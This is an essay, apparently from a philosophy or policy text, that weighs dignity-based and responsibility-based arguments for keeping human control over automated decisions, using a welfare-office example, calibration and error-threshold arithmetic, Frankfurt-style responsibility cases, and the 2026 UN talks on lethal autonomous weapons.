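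Susienka considers a version of this objection in which AI courts treat everyone exactly the same way. She replies that equal treatment is still not recognition, because no judge has acknowledged the defendant as an equal in a vulnerable position. Exam marking suggests that such acknowledgement is not always necessary. However, the marker does read the script, and students would probably object if a program predicted their marks from their earlier results.

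Good design seems able to provide much of what claimants as a group may demand, but it cannot anticipate everything a particular claimant will say. When the woman writes that she is self-employed and has no employer, she gives the office a reason that concerns her, and on Darwall's account somebody must take it seriously. This is a strong argument for having a person who can hear her and change the decision, but a weaker one for having a person decide the man's claim, since the designers already allowed for everything he has to say.

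Susienka's account may not apply to the welfare office at all. She confines it to people who already have duties to each other because of their roles, and she mostly discusses judges and doctors. A patient knows her doctor and a defendant stands in front of the judge, but a welfare claimant may never learn who handled her file. Susienka also includes the duties citizens have to one another, but these are so widely shared that it is hard to say which citizen should have borne the weight of the woman's refusal. She herself complains that recognition fails when responsibility is spread so thinly that nobody feels it.

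If the duty depended entirely on an existing relationship, an office could avoid it by never giving claimants their own caseworker. That would be perverse, and Susienka could answer the problem with the example of a patient who needs treatment that an official refuses to pay for. The patient has probably never met the official, yet Susienka thinks that someone who appreciates the stakes should make the decision and communicate it. The official's power to decide about something the patient badly needs connects them. Welfare officials have that kind of power too, at least when the claimant has no other income.

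Ober and Tasioulas avoid the problem because the right they propose depends on what is at stake for the person affected, not on her relationship with the decision-maker. It therefore applies directly to the welfare office. But it may allow an appeal in place of a human decision, so it might not give the woman a caseworker who reads her file before the letter goes out. Securing that would require combining their view of which decisions matter with Susienka's view of what decision-makers owe the people whose cases they decide.

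## The case that a machine's decision can be just

If caseworkers at a welfare office would get 300 claims wrong a month and a model would get 200 wrong, having a person decide every claim means that 100 more people a month get the wrong decision. Some of them will go without money they need, and a caseworker's attention may do little to make up for that. Writers who think a machine's decision can be just usually start from cases like this. Most of them accept that a claimant can demand more than a correct result, but they think an office can meet her other demands without having a person decide each case.

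Governments, however, mostly favor human review of important automated decisions. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed it. Together the endorsers have jurisdiction over most of the world's population.

### Four possible grounds for a human decision

Huq asks what could justify a right to a human decision. He limits the question to decisions that a state makes in large numbers and for which it has enough past data to predict well. That includes welfare claims and bail but leaves out much of what courts settle at trial. He points out that people choose a model's training data and what it should predict, so no machine decision is free of human judgement. The right is therefore meaningful only if it requires a person to judge the case after the machine has classified the claimant. Huq considers four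 reasons for requiring this and rejects them all.

One argument that a machine's decision can be just rests on accuracy. Huq notes that the United States Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a correct decision, even in capital cases. The law requires a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases, and by that standard he thinks machines usually do better than humans at tasks both can perform. He makes an exception for questions about causes and values, which he thought could not be answered with the tools of 2020.

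A right to a human decision might also rest on the claimant's own interest in taking part. Huq doubts that taking part matters much for its own sake, and he suggests that a human decision can be degrading. A hurried official may dislike a claimant or make her expose her failings to a powerful stranger, and a machine might spare her that. This does not fully address Waldron's point that a person should be able to answer the case against her, whether or not she enjoys doing so. Huq also argues that the hope of mercy cannot support a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. That argument seems too quick, because a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to have somebody read his petition.

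Claimants may also want to take part because they have information that the machine does not use. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one discovered the mistake until a conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that such cases are troubling but denies that a right of appeal to a human is the remedy. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and the people who appeal may be the wealthy or confident rather than those with a good case.

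Whether appeals do more harm than good depends on how many appellants have a good case and how often the officer hearing them makes mistakes. Suppose the office refuses 4,000 claims a month, 100 of them wrongly. Two hundred people appeal, and the officer decides nine appeals in ten correctly. If 60 of the 200 have a good case, she corrects 54 refusals and mistakenly pays 14 of the other 140 people, so appeals remove 40 mistakes on balance. If only ten have a good case, she corrects nine refusals and mistakenly pays 19 people, so appeals add ten mistakes. Appeals break even when one appellant in ten has a good case, the same proportion as the officer's error rate.

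Only one in 40 refusals is wrong, so appeals from a random sample of them would do harm, as Huq fears. But to avoid that, appellants need only be four times as likely to have a good case as refused claimants in general, which seems a modest requirement for people who know their own circumstances. The calculation also assumes that a mistaken payment is as bad as a mistaken refusal, and many people would disagree.

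Huq has two further replies. The first is that if the law fixes a closed list of relevant facts, nothing new that a claimant says can matter. The second is that if the model leaves out a fact that does matter, the office should correct the model for everyone, since hearing appeals one by one may delay the repair. The first reply works against the man with the slightly high income but not against the woman, because even a closed rule has to be applied to the right facts. As for the second, the office may not discover that its model mishandles self-employed people until one of them complains, and Huq allows that individual reviews might help to diagnose such faults.

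He next considers whether the state owes people decisions that rest on reasons and treat them as individuals. He replies that states often act without giving reasons, and that the reasons for a machine's decision are already in its design. He addresses individual treatment with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. Only the friend's belief would have been different if the screen had been red.

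Huq argues that this difference matters when a state judges what somebody did and its aim is to deter others. A person gains nothing by behaving well if penalties depend on statistics about people like her. He thinks the difference matters much less for prediction, which is what most public bodies use machine learning for.

Welfare claims don't fit that division well. The woman's eligibility is a present fact that she could prove with a tax return, so the office arguably has no reason to predict it. If the model had flagged her for fraud, as happened to families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, she would have a stronger complaint, because an accusation requires evidence about her.

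Finally, Huq considers effects on society as a whole, such as excessive trust in machines and the growing power of large organisations over individuals. He shares some of these worries but doubts that people exercising a right one at a time could do much about them. Audits, or measures aimed directly at concentrated power, seem more promising to him.

### A right to a well-calibrated decision

In place of a human decision, Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, calibration concerns whether a model's stated probabilities match what actually happens. Suppose the welfare model gives each claim a score for how likely the claimant is to qualify. The scores are calibrated if, for every score *s*, the share of claims with that score that really qualify is *s*:

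P(claimant qualifies | score = *s*) = *s*

If a model gives 1,000 claims a score of 10 per cent, about 100 of those claimants should qualify. If 300 do, the model is badly calibrated at that score, and an office that relies on it to refuse claims will refuse many more eligible people than it expects.

A model can pass this test and still treat some people badly. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 claims come from self-employed people, of whom 60 qualify, and that 40 of the other 800 claimants qualify. The total is 100, as it should be, but the rate is 30 per cent for the self-employed and five per cent for everyone else. The office therefore has to check calibration for each group separately. A calibrated model also may not be useful. If 60 per cent of all claimants qualify, a program that gives everyone a score of 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between any two claimants.

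A model can be calibrated within each group and still make mistakes more often for one group than another. In the following example, the model uses only two scores, both correct for city and country claimants, and the office grants the claims that score 80 per cent.

| Claimants | Score of 80% (granted) | Score of 20% (refused) | Eligible people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in the city | 500, of whom 400 qualify | 500, of whom 100 qualify | 100 of 500 (20%) |
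| 1,000 in the country | 100, of whom 80 qualify | 900, of whom 180 qualify | 180 of 260 (69%) |

An eligible rural claimant is more than three times as likely to lose her benefit, although no score is misleading, because fewer rural claimants qualify and the model rarely identifies those who do. Huq cites mathematical proofs that common measures of error cannot all be equal across groups, except in unusual cases. He regards the choice between them as a question of equity, not accuracy, and argues that going back to human decisions would not settle it. Caseworkers can make more mistakes and distribute them just as unevenly.

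Huq uses "well-calibrated" more loosely than statisticians do. He means at least that a tool does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards, and he leaves later work to explain what privacy, equality and fair procedure add. Industry standards are a weak test if the whole industry is careless. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads him as saying that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. That is broader than Huq's formula and perhaps easier to defend, since it would return the claims to the caseworkers if they proved more accurate.

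### Consistency and accuracy

Huq's best evidence on consistency comes from American sentencing. Federal judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Crystal Yang compared sentences before and after the change and reported in 2014 that differences between judges had doubled. A defendant assigned to a harsh judge could expect to serve about six months longer. In a later study, Yang found that racial disparities had also widened, after allowing for differences between offenders and their crimes.

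The comparison is useful because the law changed while the courts stayed the same. But it compares judges who had to follow a rule with judges who did not, and it involved no machine learning. Differences between judges' sentences are also not necessarily errors. Huq concedes that one cannot call a disparity unwarranted without some view of why courts punish. Lenient judges may have been right more often than the guidelines, though the racial disparities are harder to excuse.

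On accuracy, Huq cites a 2016 study of domestic violence cases by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes. They estimated that relying on a model's forecasts could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20 to 10 per cent. A court could also lower this share by detaining more people, including harmless ones, so the figure does not by itself show better judgement.

All three studies are old, and the systems that offices are now adopting work differently. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for an AI tool to read hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment benefit cases, analyse them and recommend a ruling. A human referee would then sign or revise it. The tool was meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Neither that time saving nor a comparison of old sentencing guidelines with judges can show whether the rulings would be right.

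Consistency also has a drawback. If 30 caseworkers decide the claims, some will refuse a self-employed woman for lacking an employer's letter, but others will see that she doesn't need one. A model that makes this mistake will refuse everyone in her position. The office can correct the model for everyone at once, though, whereas retraining 30 people takes longer and may not work.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that flaws in human decisions do not show that machines would decide better. They say that people who draw this inference overlook the complexity of both human and machine decision-making, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Like the appeal to individual justice, their objection is stronger when a rule calls for judgement than when it sets a fixed income limit. Huq largely agrees, since he thinks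 machines are unsuitable for decisions with a moral component.

### Reasons, evidence and a route of challenge

Accuracy is only part of what claimants can demand. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, describe the rest as *due consideration*, which means deciding by a procedure that responds properly to a person's moral claims on how others decide about them. A judge who decides bail by flipping a coin wrongs the defendant even if she openly admits it, because the procedure is still a bad one.

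Grant and colleagues accept that accuracy matters to due consideration. They imagine a court that has a highly accurate test of dangerousness but instead uses one called TEALEAVES, which produces random scores. If the court detains a harmless man because of his score, he is unlucky, but he also has a complaint against the court. By the same reasoning, a welfare office that knows its caseworkers are much less accurate than the model may owe claimants an explanation for leaving decisions to the caseworkers.

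But an accurate procedure can still ignore evidence that is easy to get. In another of their examples, a defendant has a long criminal record and therefore a high risk score. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his past behaviour and that surgeons have removed it. The scoring system cannot take this testimony into account, and a judge who ignored it would treat him unfairly, however accurate the scores are on average. The woman's case is similar if her file records that she is self-employed. On this view, it is not enough for the office to tell her that the model is usually right.

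Grant and colleagues only partly support machine decisions. They argue that in many contexts people should not rely on "black box" systems, whose rules even experts cannot state, because nobody can tell which evidence such a system uses. One recruitment tool, for example, learned to favour applicants named Jared. Such systems may also use other data to infer, and then rely on, facts that a decision-maker ought to set aside, such as race. An office might avoid these problems with a simpler model whose rules its staff can read. However, Grant and colleagues also hold that a moral agent should do some of the reasoning about how to treat a person. Their view therefore allows a machine to establish many of the facts but not always to decide what follows from them.

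The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation. As Grant and colleagues summarise her argument, people need explanations to navigate a system that makes decisions about them, and to check that it is fair and lawful. American credit law already does something similar by requiring lenders who refuse credit to tell applicants which features of their application counted most. If the welfare office had to do the same, it would tell the woman that her employer's letter was missing, and she could reply that she has no employer.

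*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* doubts that automated systems can supply the kind of explanation these arguments require, and recommends judging them by their outcomes. That would satisfy an auditor better than a claimant, who can check a stated reason against her own circumstances but cannot see the outcomes for 10,000 people.

These arguments suggest that a just office needs a model that its staff understand, reasons that claimants can check, and someone who can take new evidence and reverse the result. The man who was correctly refused would receive a letter stating his income and the limit. Susienka would object that nobody had considered what the refusal meant for him, but it is hard to see what such consideration would let him do that the letter would not.

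### Decisions that nobody should have to answer for

Some defenders of machine decisions argue that it can be good for nobody to be responsible. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, makes this argument about choices where moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, doctors had to allocate ventilators among patients. People may persuade themselves that such a choice is not really tragic, hand it to somebody else, or make it and live with the guilt. Handing it to another person usually just moves the distress to them, as when content moderators view traumatic material so that others don't have to.

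Danaher thinks that delegating a tragic choice to a machine can reduce the total burden, because a machine does not feel distress. But this works only if people do not trace responsibility back to whoever delegated the choice. He restricts the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose their capacity for moral judgement.

The rules give a correct answer to the woman's claim and the office got it wrong, so her case is not a tragic choice. Danaher's argument would apply better to an emergency fund with enough money for 50 of 80 desperate families. But Tasioulas's appeal to solidarity is also most persuasive in that case, since the families might want somebody to find it hard to refuse them.

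Danaher considers an objection from Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that hospital managers responsible for allocating a budget stay responsible even if they have a machine allocate it. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even if making it could not be, as when two parties sensibly take a dispute to an arbitrator. He also thinks people should not blame anyone for a tragic choice. But if that is right, a doctor who makes one deserves no blame, and the machine helps only by sparing her unfair blame.

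Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe a related danger, *agency laundering*, in which someone uses a technology to act and then lets it prevent others from demanding an account of the results. Danaher replies that this isn't wrong when nobody ought to answer for the choice, though he admits that people may falsely claim their choices were tragic. The head of the welfare office would be making that false claim if he told the woman that benefits are always a hard trade-off.

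Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) go further and argue that a government can have some reason to choose an AI system over human decision-makers, because it is bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing. In their example, which is very close to the welfare office, either people or an AI system could decide claims for financial aid. They assume that both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes and, for the sake of argument, that nobody would be fully responsible for the system's mistakes.

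Wrongdoers face punishment and guilt, but Munch and colleagues think wrongdoing also makes a person's life worse even if nobody ever finds out. They imagine a parent whose daughter Anna has died in a fight with a stranger. Either Anna or the stranger wrongfully started the fight, and the other acted in self-defence. The parent would hope that Anna was not the attacker, even if no one else could ever learn the truth.

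One objection is that human officials would also lose the good of deciding correctly. Munch and colleagues answer that wrongdoing can matter more. Suppose each correct decision scores plus ten and each wrong one minus ten. An official who decides two job applications correctly scores 20, as does one who decides three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice. Most people would rather have the first official's record.

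The example is persuasive largely because it involves prejudice. A careful caseworker who makes an honest mistake has not obviously done wrong, so the argument covers only careless and prejudiced decisions, which an office can also reduce by training or dismissing staff. Officials also get the benefit, while claimants suffer the same mistakes and have fewer people to hold to account. Munch and colleagues claim only that concern for officials' lives gives a government one reason among others to delegate decisions, and for a welfare office that reason seems small.

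### Is dignity too vague to settle cases?

Several critics reject the appeal to dignity altogether. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it a useless concept in the title of a 2003 article, and Steven Pinker published *The Stupidity of Dignity* in 2008. Huq mentions a survey that found five meanings of the word in the opinions of Supreme Court justices alone. Jon Rueda and colleagues renewed the complaint for AI ethics in a 2025 article, which Green summarises and attacks in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* Rueda and colleagues observe that people appeal to dignity on both sides of the debate about care robots. They also think the word tends either to end a discussion or to stand in for something more definite, such as equality or autonomy, and that it would be better to argue about those directly.

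Green replies that if dignity is a complicated word, the remedy is to define it. The concept's Western and Christian origins do not prevent other societies from finding it useful, and it has a practical purpose in human rights law, where it helps to protect people from atrocities. He adds that the critics argue against dignity while relying on rights that rest on it.

These replies are good reasons to keep dignity in the Universal Declaration, but they don't help much with the welfare office. Dignity can unite governments against atrocities because they need not agree on its exact meaning, but for the same reason the head of the office may not be able to use it to decide whether a caseworker must read every file. Huq's position is more moderate than Macklin's title. He thinks dignity is useful once a fuller theory gives it content, although he doubts that Waldron's or Nussbaum's theory has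 much bearing on algorithms. Susienka's account does have definite content, so anyone who rejects it needs an objection other than vagueness.

### Who sets the target?

A model is calibrated to a target, and defenders of machine decisions still have to explain who chooses that target. The welfare model learned from past cases, so its target may be what caseworkers decided rather than what claimants were entitled to. Suppose 80 of every 100 self-employed claimants without an employer's letter qualified, but caseworkers paid only 30. A model that gives such claimants a score of 30 per cent is perfectly calibrated to the caseworkers' decisions, but its score is far too low as an estimate of how many were legally entitled to payment. Comparing its scores with the office's own records cannot reveal this error.

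Sometimes a model may have no suitable target to predict. Huq mentions critics who say that there is no good measure of a defendant's propensity to violence or of a teacher's contribution to her pupils. He also observes that designers have to specify a model's goal fully in advance, whereas a human decision-maker can leave it partly open. A society may want that openness so that the meaning of a phrase like "reasonable efforts" can develop through particular cases. Huq counts this as an argument for human decisions in some institutions, but not for an individual right to them, because other parts of a political system could also keep the law open to revision.

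Even with the right target and perfect calibration, someone must decide how sure the office has to be before it pays. If *r* is the harm of refusing an eligible person and *g* the harm of paying an ineligible one, the office does least harm by granting every claim whose score is above

*g* / (*g* + *r*)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20 per cent, and the office grants many claims it would otherwise refuse. Data about past claims cannot establish that ratio, because it depends on how much a family's hardship matters compared with public money. A legislature could debate the ratio openly, or the head of the office could choose it and defend his choice to claimants. But if the ratio came with the supplier's default settings, he may not know there was a choice to make.

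## Whether the responsibility argument and the dignity argument support each other

If the head of the office never learns that somebody chose the threshold for him, critics concerned with responsibility can object that nobody has taken responsibility for how many eligible people the office turns away, and critics concerned with dignity can object that nobody has considered those people. These two complaints often occur together, and the four-step chain combines them. It starts from dignity, moves to the idea that people are responsible agents, and concludes that they must keep control over decisions about others. Fieldfisher extends that control to "any part" of a decision-making process, so the head would need the power to take back the setting of the threshold as well as the whole job.

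### The missing premise

Even if all four steps are true, it doesn't follow that people must keep ultimate control. Step three only states what somebody needs in order to be responsible. An office willing to have nobody responsible for its refusals could accept every step and still give the model permanent authority over claims. To rule that out, the four steps need the further premise that justice requires somebody to be responsible for every decision that affects other people.

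Step two does not provide this, because it concerns people's capacity for responsibility. They can have that capacity without anyone being responsible for a particular result. For example, a city with too few places at a popular school may draw lots. Nobody decides which children get in and nobody is to blame for the result, but the lottery does not treat anyone as less than a responsible agent. The officials are still responsible for holding the lottery and running it fairly.

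The chain also shifts from everybody in step two, including the woman whose claim the office refused, to whoever makes the decision in step three. Treating the woman as a responsible agent mainly limits what the office may assume about her. If it investigates her for fraud because several of her neighbours have cheated, it ignores that she makes her own choices. She could object to this even if a caseworker had full control over the investigation and was ready to answer for it.

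The move from step one to step two has a different weakness. A man with advanced dementia may be entitled to a care allowance although he is no longer a responsible agent, and nearly everyone thinks he has the same dignity as the official who handles his claim. His dignity is hard to explain if dignity rests on the capacity for responsibility. But if it rests on something else, such as the need and vulnerability that Nussbaum emphasises, step two does not follow from step one. Followers of Kant sometimes reply that he has dignity because he belongs to a species whose members normally have this capacity. That may be right, but it would mean that his dignity does not depend on anything he can do.

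The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies comes closer to supplying the missing premise, because its conception of the person includes the ability to attribute responsibility as well as to take it. People would often be unable to exercise that ability in a society where no one was responsible for most important decisions. This is a reason to keep such decisions rare, but it does not show that each of them is an injustice.

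For killing, Sparrow provided the premise in 2007, when he argued that respect for enemies requires somebody to be responsible for their deaths. For decisions in general, the best source is probably recognition respect, because the standing it protects includes making demands, and a demand needs somebody to receive it. The repaired argument would run like this:

1. Justice requires that anyone seriously affected by a decision be able to demand reasons for it.
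2. She can do that only if some person is bound to reply.
3. A person is bound to reply only if he had some control over how the decision came about.
4. So justice requires that some person have control over how every serious decision comes about.

This argument is valid and its first two premises are plausible, but the third is less secure. A new head who arrives the day after the refusal owes the woman a reply, even though he had no control over the decision. One can say that he replies for the office, which did have control, but then the argument concerns institutions rather than individual moral agents.

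The repair also weakens the conclusion, because choosing and testing a model counts as "some control over how the decision came about." Such control does not obviously include the power to reverse the decision, and it doesn't require anyone to look at the woman's file.

The original chain seems to prove more because "responsible" can mean two things in it, neither of which makes both premises convincing. If it means *blameworthy*, step three is at its strongest, but the missing premise becomes that dignity entitles everyone to have someone to blame, which is hard to believe. If it means *answerable*, it is understandable that dignity would require a responsible person, but step three is weaker because people can answer for much that they did not control in detail.

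### Whether responsibility needs the power to do otherwise

Step four, the last link, goes from ultimate control to the power to take a decision back, and it looks true by definition. But if ultimate control simply means having that power, step three amounts to the substantial claim that nobody is responsible for a decision she could not have taken back. A famous argument suggests that this claim is false.

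In a 1969 article, *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that a person is responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise. He imagined a man, Black, who wants another man, Jones, to do something. Black can make Jones do it but would rather not reveal his intentions, so he waits until Jones is about to decide and will intervene only if Jones is going to decide otherwise. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems as responsible as he would have been without Black there. Frankfurt argued that this is because Black's presence plays no part in why Jones acted.

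Fischer and Ravizza used such cases to distinguish *guidance control* from *regulative control*. Guidance control, which they think is enough for responsibility, depends on how the person's own decision process actually works. Regulative control is the power both to do something and to do something else instead. In one of their examples, a learner steers a driving-school car to the right. The instructor has his own controls and would have turned the car right himself if she had tried to go anywhere else. She has guidance control of the car but no regulative control over where it goes.

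Overrides and contractual exit clauses both provide regulative control. Suppose the head chose the model because it was cheap, and did not know that the minister would have cancelled any decision to use caseworkers. The minister never had to do anything, so claimants can hold the head responsible for his choice just as they could if the minister had been indifferent. If the head is happy with the model and never thinks of ending the arrangement, whether he could have ended it seems equally irrelevant to his responsibility, because an override that nobody uses plays no part in why the refusal went out.

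Many philosophers reject Frankfurt's argument. Robert Kane and David Widerker, among others, have asked how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example works only if people can be responsible for decisions that earlier events determined, which is part of the dispute. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently before Black had time to act.

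This matters less in an office, because a minister does not need to predict what the head will choose. He can wait until the head signs an order for more caseworkers and then cancel it. In that case the head could have chosen differently, but he lacked the power to bring about a different result, which is the power an override or an exit clause is meant to provide. So even a critic of Frankfurt can agree that the head is responsible for choosing the model, whether or not the minister would have let a different choice stand.

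### The sharks and the disconnected button

Another of Fischer and Ravizza's cases, Sharks, supports the opposite conclusion. John is walking along a beach when he sees a child struggling in the water. He believes he could save the child with little effort, but he can't be bothered, and the child drowns. Unknown to John, the water is full of sharks, which would have stopped him from reaching the child. John is to blame for not trying. But he does not seem responsible for failing to save the child, because he could not have saved the child even if he had tried.

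Neither Jones nor John had an alternative, so something else must explain why only Jones is responsible for the result. Fischer and Ravizza at first thought that people need alternatives to be responsible for omissions, though not for actions. In their 1998 book, *Responsibility and Control*, they replaced this with a single account of both. Roughly, the result has to depend on how the person moves, given the obstacles already in place, such as the sharks, and ignoring interventions merely held in reserve, such as Black's.

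Awkwardly, the account seems to imply that John would be responsible for failing to save the child if a villain had kept the sharks in a pen, ready to release them as soon as John jumped in, even though he would have had no better chance of saving the child. Someone who finds this absurd may prefer the earlier view that responsibility for an omission always requires an alternative. On either view, John is not responsible in the original case.

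This matters for delegation because an overseer's fault is usually an omission, such as an officer failing to reverse a refusal or a head failing to end the arrangement. Suppose the officer's screen has a button marked "reverse decision", but the supplier never connected it. She opens the woman's file, sees the mistake and doesn't press the button. She is to blame for not pressing it, but she is not responsible for the refusal remaining in force, because pressing it would have changed nothing. The disconnected button is like the sharks already in the water. Frankfurt's argument therefore does not show that overseers can do without a working override.

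The same reasoning applies to reclaiming. Suppose the head signed a three-year contract with no way out, and after six months he learns that half of the model's 200 monthly mistakes concern self-employed people. He does nothing, and over the next 30 months the model makes about 3,000 more of these mistakes. If he could have ended the contract, he would be responsible for letting them continue. If he has no way to stop or correct them, he is responsible only for not trying and for signing such a contract before he knew about the fault. A successor who inherits the contract is not responsible for signing it.

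So a person can be responsible for *starting* a delegation that she can't take back, but not for *continuing* one that she can't change. Step three is false as a general rule, but it is true of continued delegations, which are an important class of cases. A defender of the chain could fairly add that most of the harm from a long delegation comes after the start, when people have had time to learn what the system does. We can still trace responsibility back to the signature, as we can with the drunk driver, but signing carelessly once is a different fault from deciding every month for 30 months to ignore what the system is doing.

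The responsibility argument does not involve dignity. The head needs an exit clause to be responsible for continuing the arrangement, whether the decisions concern benefit claims or office furniture.

### An official who answers and a hearing that changes nothing

One way to test whether two arguments support each other is to look for cases that satisfy one and not the other.

Suppose an official promises to answer for every refusal. She had the model tested on unusual claims before the office used it, she studies its mistakes every month, and she can end the delegation at a day's notice. When the woman complains, the official writes back herself. She explains what went wrong, apologises, pays the arrears and changes the rules for self-employed claimants. But neither she nor anyone else considers a claim before the model decides it.

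The arrangement meets nearly all the requirements of the responsibility argument, because somebody chose it, understands it, can stop it and accepts the consequences. Susienka's objection still applies, since 4,000 people a month receive a refusal that no person has considered.

Someone who bases dignity on a right to justification, as Forst does, may see no separation between the two arguments. On this view, an official who takes responsibility by giving real reasons for the refusals and the arrangement also shows claimants much of the respect they are owed. The arguments therefore diverge only if dignity requires consideration before a decision, not just an account afterwards.

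In the opposite hypothetical case, a claimant gets an hour with a kind and attentive adjudicator who has read the whole file. She asks about the claimant's children, understands what losing the money would mean, concludes that the refusal is right and explains why. Neither of them knows that the payment system settled the matter overnight and accepts instructions only from the model, so whatever the adjudicator writes is merely archived.

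The adjudicator is responsible for how she listened and for her opinion, but not for the refusal, which she neither caused nor could have prevented. Nobody else in the room is responsible for it either. Yet the claimant has received much of what Susienka and Tasioulas want for her, because a fellow human being has considered her case and endorsed the decision.

Most people would feel cheated if they discovered how the system worked. On Waldron's account, the hour was a performance, however sincere the adjudicator was, because nothing the claimant said could affect the result. Dignity of this kind requires a decision-maker who has the power to change the result. That power would also make the adjudicator responsible for leaving a wrong refusal in place, so here the two arguments support each other.

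Even here, the two arguments have different requirements. Suppose instead that the adjudicator's ruling takes effect when she agrees with the model, and the system blocks it only when she disagrees. She agrees, for her own reasons, and refuses the claim. By Frankfurt's reasoning she is responsible for the refusal, since the block played no part in what she did. The claimant still has a complaint, because she came to change the adjudicator's mind and succeeding would have made no difference to the outcome. A fair hearing may therefore require more control than responsibility does.

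### Autonomous weapons

Critics of autonomous weapons have made both arguments together for over a decade, and each is most plausible when applied to killing. Fieldfisher's author also gave causing harm as the obvious example of a decision that people should never delegate, but included taking a *risk* of harm. That would also rule out the welfare model and most driverless cars.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate in each case. He compared this with due process in court. On his view, killing someone without human judgement is arbitrary, even if the machine picks a target that a soldier could lawfully have attacked. This demands much more than step four, because a commander who chose the weapon, set its terms and could recall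 it at any time would still violate the duty.

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, joined the two arguments more closely in a 2013 report. He held that a human being should make the decision to use lethal force and so bear responsibility for each life lost. He argued that machines have neither morality nor mortality and should not have power over life and death. He later put more weight on the victims' position, arguing that they become mere data for the weapon and cannot appeal to the humanity of a person on the other side.

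Bearing the burden of a death could mean answering for it or feeling its weight beforehand. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can answer for the deaths it causes, but she can feel their weight beforehand only in a general way, since she may not know whom it will kill. The same is true of a gunner who shells a map reference or a soldier who buries a landmine. If dignity requires somebody to consider each victim as an individual, much of ordinary warfare violates it. Some people would welcome that conclusion, but it is not specific to autonomous weapons.

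Sparrow faced this problem in *Robots and Respect* (2016), where he relied on respect more than he had in 2007. He conceded that the case for letting weapons choose targets is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in restricted settings such as combat at sea or in the air with few civilians nearby. He then drew on Thomas Nagel's idea that even people who try to kill each other stand in a personal relation that limits what they may do, and argued that a robot cannot stand in that relation to anyone.

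Sparrow saw that this argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If combatants kill *by means of* the robot, as they do with a missile, then they do stand in the relation to their victims that the argument requires. Convention then largely determines whether the method is disrespectful, much as custom determines which ways of handling a corpse are insulting. He thought even this weaker argument was enough to justify a ban.

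His analysis shows that, in the case of weapons, both arguments depend on the same doubtful premise, that the machine is an agent in its own right. If the robot does the killing, both arguments are at their strongest, because the killer is not a person and no commander did what it did. If the robot is a tool, the commander did the killing and is responsible for it, and the objection from dignity rests on convention. Using both arguments does not make the premise more likely to be true, and someone who rejects it can answer both.

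Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, was more sceptical in a 2016 essay. He warned against stretching the idea of dignity to cover everything people find repugnant about a weapon, and doubted that a weapon's autonomy makes the difference. He argued that people living under the threat of attack feel much the same terror whether or not there is a pilot. This is persuasive about what victims experience, but it does not answer Asaro's objection, which concerns how someone came to be a target and would apply even to a person who died without noticing anything.

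In a 2019 review of the debate, Amanda Sharkey, who works on the ethics of robotics, agreed that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several senses of the word, but pointed out that other weapons do too. She advised opponents to combine the dignity argument with doubts about whether the weapons can obey the law and fears that they will make war more likely. That is sensible advice for a campaign, but it treats dignity as one of several independent reasons, whereas the four-step chain makes everything else depend on dignity.

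### Where the UN talks stand

States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Responsibility has been prominent in the talks. In March 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots told delegates in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, which is almost the same as step three. That month the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, told reporters that some participants wanted new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, according to ThePrint. Existing law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. This can support either side, since one can also conclude that states and individuals already answer for what their machines do.

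The expert group's report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that such a combination may have no fixed boundary. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a separate program may confirm it and a third component may fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances. This complicates tracing an attack to a person who understood the system, because it may be impossible to say in advance what the system consists of.

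The report requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, as its chair explained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. But in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regrets that states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text. The final version dropped a reference to ethical considerations, where an appeal to dignity would naturally have fitted. It also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text therefore kept the word "control" but lost several of the properties that would help a commander foresee what a weapon will do, or help investigators identify who was behind an attack.

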